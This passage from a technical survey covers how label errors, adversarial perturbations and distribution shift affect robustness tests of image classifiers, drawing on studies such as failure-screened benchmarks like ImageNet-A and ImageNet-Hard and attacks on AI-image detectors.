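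Confusions between similar classes can also do more damage in training than symmetric noise. *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need* (2026) studies a model that picks one of several options for a text message. By interpolating between training runs, it estimates that 3.5% symmetric noise lowers accuracy by 0.1 points, while the same amount of noise between easily confused options lowers it by 1.3 points. *A Comparative Analysis of Influence Signals for Data Debugging* (2025) cites earlier work in which 20% class-dependent noise reduced test accuracy by up to about 20%. It contrasts this with symmetric noise, which some training methods provably tolerate.

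Some findings carry over from random flips to human errors. Bathula and Joshi (2026), in *Fisher Rank Inflation*, measured how many different directions the gradients of individual training examples point in. This number rose while networks were memorising false labels and fell afterwards, both with random flips and with human errors on CIFAR-10. At the peak, about 94 of the 100 examples that contributed most to it had false human labels. Random flips are thus a fair way to study how memorisation unfolds, but a poor basis for predicting how much harm human errors do or how easy those errors are to find.

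### False labels from corrupted images

Experimenters can't control the noise in human labels. In *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions*, Islam, Kristiadi and Milani (2026) try to combine control with realism. They corrupt each input, for example by blurring a photograph, and have several different models classify the result. The models' averaged predictions become a soft label, which spreads its probability over several classes. For methods that need a single label, the benchmark uses the answer of one randomly chosen model. It has 90 settings, based on CIFAR-10, MNIST and census income data. On CIFAR-10, noise rates run from 8.3% to 75.0%.

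Islam and colleagues then trained classifiers on the uncorrupted CIFAR-10 images with these labels and tested them on clean data. Besides ordinary training, they used Co-Teaching and DivideMix, two methods that treat training examples with a high loss as probably mislabelled. For comparison, they used PL-IDN, an older benchmark in which imperfect models label uncorrupted images.

| Source of the false labels | Noise rate | Ordinary training | Co-Teaching | DivideMix |
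|---|---|---|---|---|
| PL-IDN, noisiest version | 47.8% | 63.3% | 65.8% | 57.8% |
| Images with reduced contrast | 47.3% | 59.1% | 42.8% | 45.2% |
| Images with random pixel noise | 49.2% | 60.6% | 44.9% | 45.8% |

At nearly the same noise rate, Co-Teaching is slightly better than ordinary training on PL-IDN but much worse on the new benchmark. A paper that reported only the noise rate could therefore support either conclusion. The two benchmarks gave similar results at noise rates of about 10% and 20%.

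Islam and colleagues argue that false labels can suit the corrupted images, so that they no longer produce a high loss. This can't fully explain the results in the table, because the classifiers trained on uncorrupted images. The concentration of the false labels is a more likely cause. With random pixel noise, the share of images labelled "frog" rose by 22 percentage points, and only 24% of the images with that label showed frogs. A network can fit such a common error early in training, and the false labels then no longer produce a high loss.

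Islam and colleagues compared the labels with human ones using CIFAR-10H, which records how many people chose each class for an image. Their soft labels were closer to the human distributions than PL-IDN's at all three noise levels. At a noise rate of about 10%, for instance, the distance was 0.133 for images with mild frost and 0.180 for PL-IDN.

However, the distance mostly follows the noise rate. When Islam and colleagues kept only images that all the models had classified correctly before the corruption, the noise rate for mild frost fell to 2.8% and the distance to 0.051. Only 5.1% of the human labels in CIFAR-10H are wrong, so any benchmark with half its labels wrong will be far from it. Islam and colleagues add that CIFAR-10H doesn't show how people would label badly corrupted images, and that a different set of models might produce different errors. The benchmark is useful for finding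 training methods that depend on one kind of noise, but experimenters still need human labels to estimate how a method will cope with annotators' mistakes.

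## Test samples whose reference label is wrong

Except in tests with injected label noise, testers usually don't know which labels are wrong. When a model fails on a sample, they usually assume that the sample was hard and its label correct. This assumption can be wrong in two common situations. An attack can change what an image shows while the tester keeps the old label, and a benchmark built from samples that models get wrong can accumulate images that were mislabeled from the start.

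### The original label or the truth at the altered input

As the five-point example showed, the corrupted instance rule (which keeps the original label) and the error region rule (which uses the correct label at the altered input) can disagree when an alteration crosses the true boundary. The gap can be large even for a model that is almost never wrong on clean data. *Adversarial Risk and Robustness* gives an example in which each input is a string of 100 random bits and the correct answer is "yes" only if 20 particular bits are all 1. A standard learning algorithm starts by requiring all 100 bits to be 1 and drops a requirement whenever a "yes" example in the training data violates it. But only about one input in a million is a "yes" example, so a training set of 7,232 inputs almost never contains one, and the model keeps all 100 requirements. It therefore answers "no" to nearly every input,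 which is nearly always correct.

An adversary has to turn every 0 into a 1 to make this model output "yes". This takes about 50 changes on average, so the model looks very robust when judged by the original label. But changing only the zeros among the 20 bits that matter, about 10 changes, makes the correct answer "yes" while the model still outputs "no". The corrupted instance rule therefore overstates the number of changes the model can withstand by a factor of five.

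*Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* (2023) describes the extreme case, in which the adversary can turn any input into any other. A model that always gives the same answer then does best when scored against the original labels, whereas the correct labelling rule does best when scored against the true labels of the altered inputs.

The error region rule is closer to what most people mean by a wrong answer, but it requires correct labels for inputs that don't exist until the attack has run, and for images a person has to look at them. *Reliable learning in challenging environments* includes a compromise in which the adversary may use only alterations that leave the correct label unchanged. Under this compromise, the flawed model in the five-point example would score 88% at every budget from 0.4 to 0.8, and the perfect rule would score 100%. *On the (Un-)Avoidability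 of Adversarial Examples* (2021) proposes something similar, in which a model has to keep its answer constant around a point only as far as the best possible predictor does. Both approaches still require knowing the truth near each test point, and the 2021 paper states that its loss can't be estimated directly from a sample.

### Robust models that miss a change of class

Keeping the original label can also hide errors. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) altered handwritten digits from MNIST so that people would see a different digit. They selected 100 test images at random and altered them automatically, using the most similar image of another class as a guide and an ℓ∞ budget of 0.4 on a pixel scale of 0 to 1. One of the researchers altered 50 images by hand. Forty people labelled the results,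 and at least 70% of them agreed on a new digit for 37 of the 100 automatic alterations and 44 of the 50 manual ones.

One model in the study had a certified robust accuracy of 87% at this budget. On the 100 automatic alterations, it matched the original label 96% of the time but the human label only 63% of the time. On the manual alterations, it matched the human label 12% of the time. The certificate is sound, but it covers images that no longer show the original digit. Because the starting images were a random sample, the 12% figure also suggests that the model's robust accuracy under the error region rule is at most about 12%, if the human labels are correct.

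Training for robustness made this kind of error more common. On images that people relabelled after changes of up to 0.3, an undefended network agreed with 33% of the new labels, while a network adversarially trained at that budget agreed with none of them. *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026) examines a more extreme case, where the perturbation is so large that people no longer recognise the object but the model's prediction stays the same. The corrupted instance rule counts that as a success, although no label would be correct.

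### Altered images that people also misread

A budget of 0.4 is nearly 13 times the usual CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255, so the MNIST study does not show whether the usual CIFAR-10 test has the same problem. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) looked for the problem in that test in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*. Their best network withstood AutoAttack on 7,371 of the 10,000 test images. Three members of the research team and GPT-4 labelled the attacked versions of the other 2,629 and rated their confidence in each label as high or low.

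An image counted as valid if at least two of the four people classified it correctly, or if one did so with high confidence. By this rule, 1,902 images were valid and 727 were invalid. For 39% of the invalid images, most of the people made the same wrong choice as the network. The other invalid images showed no clear object.

| | All 10,000 images | Without the 727 invalid images |
|---|---|---|
| Network | 73.71% | 79.49% |
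| People (estimated average) | 90.46% | 96.46% |

The human figures assume that people would be right on all 7,371 images that the network got right. People labelled only the other 2,629, with an average accuracy of about 64%. Bartoldson and colleagues point out that their forecasts of robust accuracy also level off at roughly 90%, even with unlimited computing power and ideal synthetic training data. The match is suggestive, but the forecasts extend far beyond any network they trained.

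The panel was small and hardly neutral, with three people from one team. They also misidentified more than a tenth of the images before the attack, so the attack can't account for all their errors. The network's adjusted score is biased upward, because the panel saw only the network's failures, and removing failures can only raise a score. Some of the 7,371 successes may also be invalid, like the MNIST digits that changed class without changing the model's answer. If 5% of the successes were invalid, removing them too would lower the adjusted score from 79.5% to 78.6%.

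It is also unclear whether one invalid altered version justifies removing an image from the test. An attack returns a single misclassified version, and the perturbation set may contain others that are valid failures. The network's clean accuracy was 93.68%, so it misclassified 632 of the 2,629 images without any alteration. Testers also cannot reuse the list of 727 for another model, because an attack on that model would produce different versions.

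Attacks on robust networks seem especially likely to produce invalid images. In *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* (Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo, 2023), people saw attacked photographs for a fifth of a second and chose among nine kinds of animal. Attacks designed against an ordinary network hardly affected their answers. With attacks designed against an adversarially trained network, about 90% of answers at the largest budget no longer matched the original category.

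That budget allowed perturbations with an ℓ2 norm of up to 30, about five times the largest possible under the usual ImageNet limit of 4/255 per pixel value, so the experiment doesn't show that standard ImageNet tests contain many invalid images. But it suggests that the original label becomes less reliable as defences improve, because an attack on a better model has to change more of what people see.

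*A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (Fort, 2025) includes a later anecdote about attacks at 8/255. A lecture audience, choosing from a short list of classes, mistook an attacked picture of a house for a road and one of the sea for a mountain, as the model had. The note is mainly about a simpler source of invalid images. Other researchers had reported that their attack reduced the accuracy of a defence Fort helped design to nearly zero. Their code applied the 8/255 limit to the change from the previous round's output instead of the change from the original image, so after 20 rounds the perturbation could reach 160/255. With the limit applied correctly, Fort's preliminary figure for the defence's accuracy was above 20%.

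### Checking altered images, or excluding the bad ones in advance

A small panel of people can catch severe problems of this kind. In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025), six people labelled images covered by geometric masks, with 25 images at each difficulty level and ten classes to choose from. Their average accuracy was above 93% at every level, so the reference label still fit most of the masked images.

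*SCOOTER* (Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues, 2025) uses human judgement in its definition of an adversarial example for attacks without a norm limit, such as recolouring. People's most common label must stay the same after the change, and the model must predict a different one. People must also not rate the altered image as noticeably more modified than the original. The paper's study with 346 participants tested the last requirement, and all six attacks failed it. Those failures are little evidence that the labels became wrong, because an image of a horse can look recoloured and still show a horse.

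Another approach is to design a perturbation set that leaves out changes of class. Muthukumar, Pal and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality*, measure an alteration δ by how far it moves the input towards another class:

$$d(x, \delta) = \sup_{u}\; \frac{\max(\langle \delta, u\rangle,\, 0)}{g(x,u)}$$

The variable u ranges over the directions in which the correct label eventually changes, and g(x, u) is the distance to that change. In the five-point example, −0.5 lies 0.5 from the true boundary, so a move of 0.4 to the right scores 0.8, and a move of any length to the left scores 0. Any limit on the score below 1 keeps every point on its own side of the boundary. Nobody knows where the boundary is for photographs, so Muthukumar and colleagues estimate the directions from training images of other classes. Their set of allowed changes can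 include heavy noise and blur that leave an object recognisable, but exclude an equally large change that turns it into something else.

Such a set can be no more accurate than the estimate used to define it. Tramèr and colleagues prove that constructing a distance that always puts inputs of the same class closer together than inputs of different classes is as hard as building a perfect classifier. With such a distance, one could classify every input correctly by its nearest labelled neighbour.

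Using robust models to decide what an altered image shows would be cheaper, but their choices may not match people's. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, generated 1,008 images on which pairs of robust ImageNet models disagreed, and asked 60 people to choose between the two classes. Seventeen other robust models agreed with a person's choice 67.3% of the time on average, while people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time; guessing would give 50%. The gap is probably smaller on ordinary attacked photographs, but testers need a judge mainly for images whose class is in doubt.

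### What a failure screen collects

When models come close to perfect scores on a benchmark, researchers often build a harder one with a failure screen, which keeps only the samples whose labels differ from the chosen models' answers. This also keeps samples where the models are right and the label is wrong. In *Hard or Mislabeled?*, Guo (2026) measured how often this happens by running screens on ImageNet's 50,000 validation images, which people have relabelled twice.

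For ReImageNet, the more recent relabelling, annotators drew a box around every noticeable object. Guo counts an original label as wrong if its class is not among the boxed objects, which is true for 11.1% of images. For ReaL, the older relabelling, raters accepted or rejected classes proposed by models, and 15.7% of the original labels are wrong according to these ratings. The two relabellings agree on whether the original label is right for 86% of images.

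Guo tested 103 classifiers, including 66 trained with ImageNet labels that formed the main group. All 66 got 1,892 images wrong. Of those with a clear ReImageNet annotation, 61% had a wrong label (69% by ReaL). To see how the share rises from 11.1% to 61%, let π be the share of wrong labels among all images, c the share of mislabelled images that survive the screen, and f the share of all images that survive. The mislabelled survivors are then a fraction πc of the whole set, and their share of the survivors is

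$$\theta = \frac{\pi c}{f}$$

Here f is 1,892 out of 50,000, or 3.8%. Solving for c gives 0.61 × 0.038 / 0.111, or about 21%. The same calculation for correctly labelled images gives 0.39 × 0.038 / 0.889, or about 1.7%.

| | All images (approx.) | Survivors (approx.) | Survival rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong label | 5,550 | 1,150 | 21% |
| Correct label | 44,450 | 740 | 1.7% |

Nearly four fifths of the mislabelled images drop out, presumably because at least one of the 66 models makes the same mistake as the original annotators. Correctly labelled images drop out much more often, so a mislabelled image is about 12.5 times as likely to remain. This raises the mislabelled share from a ninth of the full set to a majority of the remaining images.

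Another 26% of the survivors are not clearly hard images either, because they have a correct label but show several labelled objects, and a model may have named one of the other objects. Only 11% (204 images) show a single, correctly labelled object that no model can name, which is what the builder of a hard benchmark wants.

The stricter the screen, the larger the share of remaining images with wrong labels. A single ResNet-50 gets a quarter of the images wrong, and 28% of those have a wrong label. Each time the number of remaining images halves, that share grows by a factor of about 1.34 if the builder adds models, or 1.49 if the builder gives one model more attempts at each image. Going from one ResNet-50 to all 66 models halves the number of remaining images about 2.7 times, which gives a share of 28% × 1.34^2.7 = 62%, close to the measured 61%.

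On ImageNet's validation images, Guo's fitted curve predicted the results for two new families of models with an average error of 2.4 points. It did worse on the new images in ImageNet-V2, where it predicted that 46% of the images all 66 models got wrong would be mislabelled. The actual share was 67%. On CIFAR-10, only 0.8% of labels disagree with most human votes, but one of the strictest screens for images the models fail on left 13 images, 7 of them mislabelled. A mislabelled image was roughly 145 times as likely to pass that screen as a correctly labelled one, because the models hardly ever failed on correctly labelled images.

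People who clean datasets use the same signal for the opposite purpose, ranking images by models' confidence in the given label and then inspecting or discarding those with the lowest confidence. When Guo took as many images from the bottom of such a ranking as the 66-model screen had kept, the two sets shared 77% of their images. Questions about pictures that models fail also tend to be ones that people answer differently. In VQA v2, which collects ten human answers per question, fewer than half of the annotators gave the official answer for 19% of a sample of questions, compared with 66% of the questions that six models all failed. Such disagreement doesn't prove that the official answer is wrong, but it makes it hard to blame the models for every failure.

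### ImageNet-A and ImageNet-Hard

The steps after the screen also matter. ImageNet-A's builders collected web photographs that a ResNet-50 misclassified, and people then selected clear pictures of a single object. Guo had one annotator label 200 of the published images without seeing any model's answer. Of the 140 images the annotator could decide on, 10% had a wrong label (95% interval 5% to 16%). That is no higher than ImageNet's 11.1%, so Guo finds no measurable increase in wrong labels.

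The finding doesn't rule out a somewhat larger share of wrong labels in ImageNet-A than in ImageNet. For the 200 classes that ImageNet-A uses, the share in ImageNet is 6.5%, and the interval includes values more than twice as high. Depending on how many of the 60 undecided images have wrong labels, the share in the sample could be from 7% to 37%. The screen itself does raise the share of wrong labels. When Guo applied a version of it to ImageNet's validation images from those classes, 24.1% of the images it kept had wrong labels. The human selection that followed the screen in ImageNet-A's construction probably removed many such images from the published benchmark.

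ImageNet-Hard consists of images that a CLIP model misclassified in all 324 zoomed crops. Its builders removed 2,280 images with debatable labels and estimated that 14.7% of the remaining labels were wrong. About half of its 10,980 images come from ImageNet, and ReImageNet has clear annotations for 5,464 of those. Of these 5,464 images, 32% show none of the answers that the benchmark accepts. For images from other sources, such as sketches, Guo's annotator put the share of wrong labels at 41%.

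A model that named only objects in the picture could therefore score at most 68% on the ImageNet half. The best of the 103 models scored 62.5%, and some of its points came from matching wrong labels. The formula for symmetric noise can't recover that model's true accuracy, because the screen made the label errors depend on the models' answers.

### Relabelling, accepting several answers and dropping samples

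Guo rescored the ImageNet half in two ways. The lenient version accepts the original label and any class that ReImageNet's annotators found. The strict version accepts only the classes they found and leaves out images without any ImageNet class.

| Scoring | Best model, original answers | Best model, corrected answers |
|---|---|---|
| Lenient, 5,464 images | 62.5% | 70.5% |
| Strict, 4,767 images | 64.3% | 65.3% |

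Accepting several answers is fair when an image shows several objects, but lenient scoring also still counts plainly wrong answers as correct. Under strict scoring, the model gained credit for 26% of its original errors and lost it for 13% of its original successes. Because it had more successes than errors, the gains and losses nearly cancelled out, so a small change in accuracy can hide large changes in which answers count as correct.

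Rankings changed little. Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical orders and −1 for reversed ones, was 0.93 between the original and strict rankings, so about 3.5% of model pairs swapped order. No model in the top ten moved by more than two places. Someone who only wants to pick the best model may therefore not need corrected labels, at least on this benchmark.

Conclusions about robustness were more sensitive. For 22 models trained on images and captions, correcting the answers raised mean effective robustness on ImageNet-Hard from −3.7 points, below the trend, to +2.1, above it. On the half that people had relabelled, however, it rose only from −12.5 to −8.4. The change of sign therefore depends on the other half, where two AI judges, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, made the corrections. An image–text model had proposed some of the classes they chose from, which may have favoured models of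 the same type.

The AI judges make relabelling much cheaper, but how well they work depends on the images. They jointly caught 68% of the wrong labels on ImageNet validation images that had passed a screen, 40% on a sample from the ImageNet half of ImageNet-Hard, and only one of the 14 that the annotator found on ImageNet-A. A builder needs to test such judges against human labels for the same kind of image before using them. Human relabelling is the better standard, but ReImageNet and ReaL still disagree about one original label in seven.

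Dropping doubtful samples avoids the need to decide their correct labels, but it can make a test too easy. Suppose 100 of 1,000 images have wrong labels and another 100 are correctly labelled but hard. A model is right on 95% of the remaining 800 and on 40% of the hard ones, so its accuracy on the 900 correctly labelled images is 88.9%. If the tester drops every image on which annotators disagree, and this removes all the mislabelled images and 60 of the hard ones, the model's accuracy on the 840 images left rises to 92.4%.

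Guo's strictest cleaning removed more than 92% of the images screened. The screened images were the 5,735 validation images that at least 50 of the 66 models got wrong, and 36 other models averaged 22% accuracy on them. Guo kept only the 444 images for which both relabellings gave the original label and no other. The same 36 models averaged 44% on these, so the cleaned set is still hard. But it contains no scenes with several labelled objects, which are common in ordinary photographs and a real source of difficulty.

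## Whether one robustness test can stand in for another

Testing a model under attack, on shifted data and after training on noisy labels takes three evaluations, so testers would like one to cover the others. The strongest case is for using the attack test in place of the test on shifted data. If deployment only replaces each input with a member of its perturbation set and leaves the correct label unchanged, accuracy in deployment is at least the robust accuracy, by the easier direction of the Wasserstein equivalence. A model with a robust accuracy of 73% would then be right at least 73% of the time after any such change, and testers would not need data from the new site to establish this.

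The guarantee fails if deployment also changes how often inputs occur. In the five-point example, model f has a robust accuracy of 88% at a budget of 0.4, but its accuracy after the shift is 80% because an input that it misclassifies becomes ten times as common. If no input becomes more than w times as common, the error rate in deployment is at most w times the adversarial risk. For f, this bound guarantees an accuracy of at least 76% when w is 2, but it gives no guarantee when w is 10.

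The guarantee also requires a proven lower bound on robust accuracy, since attacks only estimate it from above.

### Changes that a small-norm set leaves out

The premise most likely to fail is that the perturbation set contains the changes that occur in deployment. Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas and colleagues (2020), in *Optimism in the Face of Adversity*, describe the usual set as a ball whose radius researchers choose to keep perturbations small or even imperceptible. But a new camera can change images visibly. If it brightens every pixel by a tenth of the scale, the change is more than three times the usual CIFAR-10 limit of 8/255. If it points slightly further to the left, pixels at the edge of a dark doorway in a white wall can change by nearly the whole scale, about 32 times the limit.

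A new hospital brings new patients as well as new scanners, and an X-ray of a new patient isn't an altered version of any X-ray in the old test set. Similarly, a perturbation set that allows two changed letters per sentence doesn't include "I dinnae ken" as a version of "I don't know". *A Survey on Out-of-Distribution Evaluation of Neural NLP Models* (2023) treats attacked text, text from new domains and examples that contradict a dataset's biases as kinds of distribution shift, but testers still generate the three in different ways.

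Enlarging the ball to include such changes doesn't help much, because it then also includes images of something else, like the altered MNIST digits.

Robust accuracy can be lower than accuracy on shifted data even though the perturbation set doesn't guarantee it. *OODRobustBench* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) evaluated 706 models trained to resist attacks. For all 20 CIFAR-10 models in its main table, average accuracy on shifted data was 4 to 22 percentage points higher than robust accuracy on the original test set. A stronger shift could reverse this order.

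### Synthetic tests as predictors of natural shifts

A model's result on one robustness test might predict its result on another without guaranteeing it. Taori and colleagues tested this in 2020 with 204 ImageNet models and 213 test conditions. Among models with extra training data or a robustness method, effective robustness on ImageNet-V2 was only weakly correlated with effective robustness to synthetic corruptions (r = 0.24) and almost uncorrelated with the drop in accuracy under PGD attacks (r = −0.05).

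These low figures are partly due to the choice of ImageNet-V2, where few models departed from the trend. If most of the remaining differences between models are due to chance, no other test can predict them well. But the comparison with the other natural shifts led to similar conclusions. Accuracy on brightened or blurred images was a somewhat better predictor than the average over all corruptions, but training on such images gave models no substantial effective robustness to new datasets.

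Resistance to attacks was, however, the best synthetic predictor of consistency across neighbouring video frames, which differ from each other about as little as an attacked image differs from its original. On ImageNet-R, a set of drawings and other renditions, one adversarially trained model also had an effective robustness of +22.7 points and was 5.7 points more accurate than its undefended counterpart. A plausible reason is that adversarial training discourages reliance on fine texture, which many drawings lack.

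Later work found that adversarial training can also make models worse under natural shifts. *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models* (2023) compared 55 ImageNet models and found a trade-off between adversarial and natural robustness within the same architecture. Pre-training, by contrast, significantly improved natural robustness.

Results on one natural-looking shift can be a poor guide to results on another. In *CNS-Bench* (2025), the ranking of models stayed the same as images became more like cartoons but changed as they became more like paintings.

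### Shortcuts that help against attacks

*Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness* (Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi, 2022) explains why making a model more resistant to attacks can make it less robust to distribution shift. It studies a linear model with core features, which determine the answer, and spurious features, which only accompany the core ones in the training data. An attack with budget ε can change the model's output by at most ε times a norm of its weights. This norm is the largest absolute weight for an ℓ1 attack, the Euclidean length of the weight vector for ℓ2, and the sum of absolute weights for ℓ∞.

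Suppose a model is trained on a core feature and a spurious feature that always equals it in the training data. The model can put all its weight on the core feature or split the same weight between the two, and its outputs on clean data will be the same. The table shows how far an attack with a budget of 1 can move the output in each case.

| Weights (core, spurious) | ℓ1 attack | ℓ2 attack | ℓ∞ attack |
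|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.71 | 1 |
| 0.5, 0.25 (spurious feature has twice the scale) | 0.5 | 0.56 | 0.75 |

Splitting the weight between the two features protects against ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks, but it protects against ℓ∞ attacks only when the spurious feature has the larger scale. Adversarial training therefore encourages the model to use the spurious feature, and half of the model's output becomes unreliable at a site where the two features are no longer correlated.

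To check this on images, Moayeri and colleagues tested 20 adversarially trained ResNets, ten for each of the ℓ2 and ℓ∞ norms. They first divided each model's accuracy on shifted data by its accuracy on ImageNet. This ratio was roughly constant for synthetic corruptions, but it was lower for adversarially trained models than for ordinary ones on ObjectNet, which has photographs of household objects against unusual backgrounds and from odd angles. The lower ratio is weak evidence, because a less accurate model can have one even if it follows the usual trend. On the line that Recht and colleagues fitted for ImageNet-V2, a model with 80% accuracy on ImageNet keeps 86% of that accuracy, while one with 60% keeps 77%.

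The experiments on backgrounds are more convincing. When the researchers pasted objects onto backgrounds from random classes instead of the object's own class, an ordinary ResNet-50 lost 9.7% of its accuracy, and one trained against large ℓ2 attacks lost 18.9%. The drop was larger than in ordinary networks for nine of the ten ℓ2 models and five of the ten ℓ∞ models. The researchers also tinted CIFAR-10 images so that the colour hinted at the class. The more reliable the hint, the better the adversarially trained network did under attack on test images with the same tint. A good score in an attack test on P can thus come partly from a shortcut that fails on Q.

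Wang, Pan and Wang (2026), in *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness*, find that the trade-off does not always hold. They train a linear classifier on data with one core and one spurious feature, perturb the training data against it, and train a second classifier on the result. They then test both classifiers on data where the spurious feature is uninformative. With ℓ∞ perturbations, the second classifier can outperform the first if the spurious correlation in training was moderate. If the correlation was strong, it can still do so provided the core feature separates the classes more clearly than the spurious one. If the spurious feature separates them more clearly, both ℓ2 and ℓ∞ perturbations can make the second classifier perform worse than the first.

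Suppose the two classes are centred at +2 and −2 on the core feature and at +1 and −1 on the spurious one. An ℓ∞ perturbation of 0.5 moves every value towards the other class, leaving the centres at ±1.5 and ±0.5. The core feature loses a quarter of its separation and the spurious feature loses half, so we would expect the second classifier to rely more on the core feature.

Standard adversarial training gave matching results, but all the experiments used linear models and synthetic data with two features. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that separability is hard to measure in real data. A tester therefore can't yet use their conditions to decide whether an attack test will reliably indicate performance under a particular shift.

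### Three scores and their combination

Conditions also occur together. A spammer may attack a filter after users' habits have changed, and the filter's training labels may have been noisy from the start. A tester cannot calculate the joint effect of these conditions from their separate effects. In this invented example, two models classify the same ten samples, and both are right on all ten when none of the conditions is present.

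| | Samples failed under attack | Samples failed with a new camera | Samples failed after training on noisy labels | Each separate score | Score if no other samples fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 1, 2 | 1, 2 | 1, 2 | 80% | 80% |
| Model B | 1, 2 | 3, 4 | 5, 6 | 80% | 40% |

The last column assumes that a sample fails under combined conditions exactly when it fails under at least one of them alone. In practice, more samples can fail, because conditions that are harmless separately may cause an error together. In the five-point example, f answers "plus" above 0.2. Suppose there is an additional point at 0.8. A new sensor that lowers every reading by 0.3 moves it to 0.5, and an attack with a budget of 0.4 can lower it only to 0.4, so f is right in both cases. Together, the sensor and the attack can lower it to 0.1, where f is wrong because the correct answer is still "plus".

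### Attacks on shifted data

To measure this kind of combination, a tester draws the base points from Q instead of P and attacks those:

$$R^{\mathrm{adv}}_Q(f)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim Q}\Big[\sup_{x'\in U(x)}\ell(f(x'),y)\Big]$$

Li, Wang and colleagues did this for 23 shifts, including 15 synthetic corruptions. These are four of their CIFAR-10 models, named after their training methods, with an attack budget of 8/255.

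| Model | Original images | Shifted images | Original images, attacked | Shifted images, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BDM (largest version) | 93.2% | 76.0% | 70.7% | 44.4% |
| HAT | 88.1% | 69.4% | 60.9% | 35.1% |
| TRADES | 84.9% | 66.5% | 52.6% | 31.6% |
| FBF | 83.3% | 64.9% | 43.3% | 25.3% |

BDM misclassifies 24.0% of images under the shift alone and 29.3% under the attack alone. Even if these were entirely different images, it would still classify 46.7% correctly under both, but it managed only 44.4%. Some failures therefore seem to occur only when the shift and the attack are combined. The comparison is rough because half of the shifted score comes from newly collected images, which have no counterparts in the original test set.

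Distribution shift lowered the models' robust accuracy by an average of 18 percentage points on CIFAR-10 under ℓ∞, 20 under ℓ2 and 27 on ImageNet. Li, Wang and colleagues add that models with higher robust accuracy lose more of it. This is true in percentage points, with BDM losing 26.3 and FBF 18.0, but BDM loses a slightly smaller share of its original robust accuracy (37% against 42%).

Models' robustness ranking under a shift is easier to predict than their robust accuracy. Under many shifts, robust accuracy on shifted data rose almost linearly with robust accuracy on the original data, so an attack test on the original data is a reasonable first filter for models that will face similar attacks on shifted data. But some models deviated sharply from this pattern. Under Gaussian noise, HAT lost 46 points of robust accuracy, compared with 9 for the average model.

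Switching to a different attack changed the ranking more. Under the kind of attack used in training, BDM scored 70.7% and a model called HE scored 53.8%. Across six unfamiliar attacks, including recolouring and small spatial distortions, HE averaged 46.2% and BDM averaged 35.8%.

Rankings can also reverse when models learn from different domains. In *TAROT*, Yang, Lee and Kim (2025) train models on labelled images from a source domain and unlabelled images from a target domain. In one experiment, the source was art and the target was ordinary photographs of the same kinds of objects. They tested the models on art and on two domains absent from training, clipart and product pictures. The table gives accuracy without an attack, then accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255.

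| Method | Art (source) | Clipart (unseen) | Product pictures (unseen) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RFA | 99.6% / 47.0% | 42.5% / 21.5% | 51.6% / 21.5% |
| Pseudo-labels | 41.8% / 19.4% | 42.0% / 31.4% | 52.4% / 37.2% |
| TAROT | 98.4% / 64.2% | 47.9% / 35.2% | 58.3% / 39.5% |

RFA makes a model's internal features resemble those of a robust network, while the pseudo-label method trains on another model's guesses about the target images. Without an attack, the two are about equally accurate on the unseen domains. Under attack, RFA is far ahead on art, but the pseudo-label method is ahead by 10 points on clipart and 16 on product pictures. Neither a shift test nor an attack test on the source would have predicted this reversal. Its size is somewhat uncertain, because accuracies near 100% suggest that RFA and TAROT had trained on the same art images used to test them.

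Attacking shifted data normally requires labels for it. Yang and colleagues prove a bound that offers a partial way around this. Let h be any reference classifier, such as a more accurate but undefended model. If an attack makes f wrong about an input, then either f's answer differs from the one h gave on the unaltered input, or h was wrong there. Therefore

$$R^{\mathrm{adv}}_Q(f)\;\le\;\Pr_{x\sim Q}\big[\exists\, x'\in U(x): f(x')\neq h(x)\big]+R_Q(h)$$

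If attacks can make f disagree with h on at most 30% of inputs, and h is wrong on 10%, the adversarial risk is at most 40%. The tester can estimate the disagreement rate without labels, although an attack may miss some disagreements. Estimating h's error rate still requires a labelled sample from Q, or a good reason to trust h on Q.

### Attacks that have to survive processing

In those experiments, the adversary alters an image that has already shifted. On social media the order is usually the reverse, because the adversary uploads a picture and the platform then resizes and compresses it. Budhkar, Dhara and Sheth (2026), in *The Deployment Gap in AI Media Detection*, attack detectors of AI-generated images under these conditions. The adversary looks for a perturbation δ that makes the detector answer "real" on average over random processing steps t:

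$$\min_{\delta}\;\mathbb{E}_{t}\big[\ell\big(f(t(x+\delta)),\ \text{real}\big)\big]$$

The perturbation may change pixels by up to 16/255, but only in a band across the top or bottom of the image, where a meme's caption would go.

Without an attack, a detector based on CLIP had an AUC of about 0.997 and mistook 1% of generated images for real ones. Under attack, its AUC fell to 0.938 and it mistook 35.6% of generated images for real ones. The paper's main results table instead gives 78% for these mistakes under attack, with an overall accuracy of 88.5%. These two figures can't both be right for the balanced test set that the paper describes, because missing 78% of the generated half would limit accuracy to 61%. The AUC of 0.938 and the 35.6% figure are consistent with each other and so more credible.

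Budhkar and colleagues report no result for processing without an attack, so it's unclear how much of the decline comes from the processing and how much from the attack. Their real images also come from STL-10, whose very small pictures they had to enlarge, so the detectors may have learned to recognise blur. The attack is a good model for testing detectors in use, but these figures are weak evidence of how commercial detectors would fare.

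### Label noise and its effects on the other two tests

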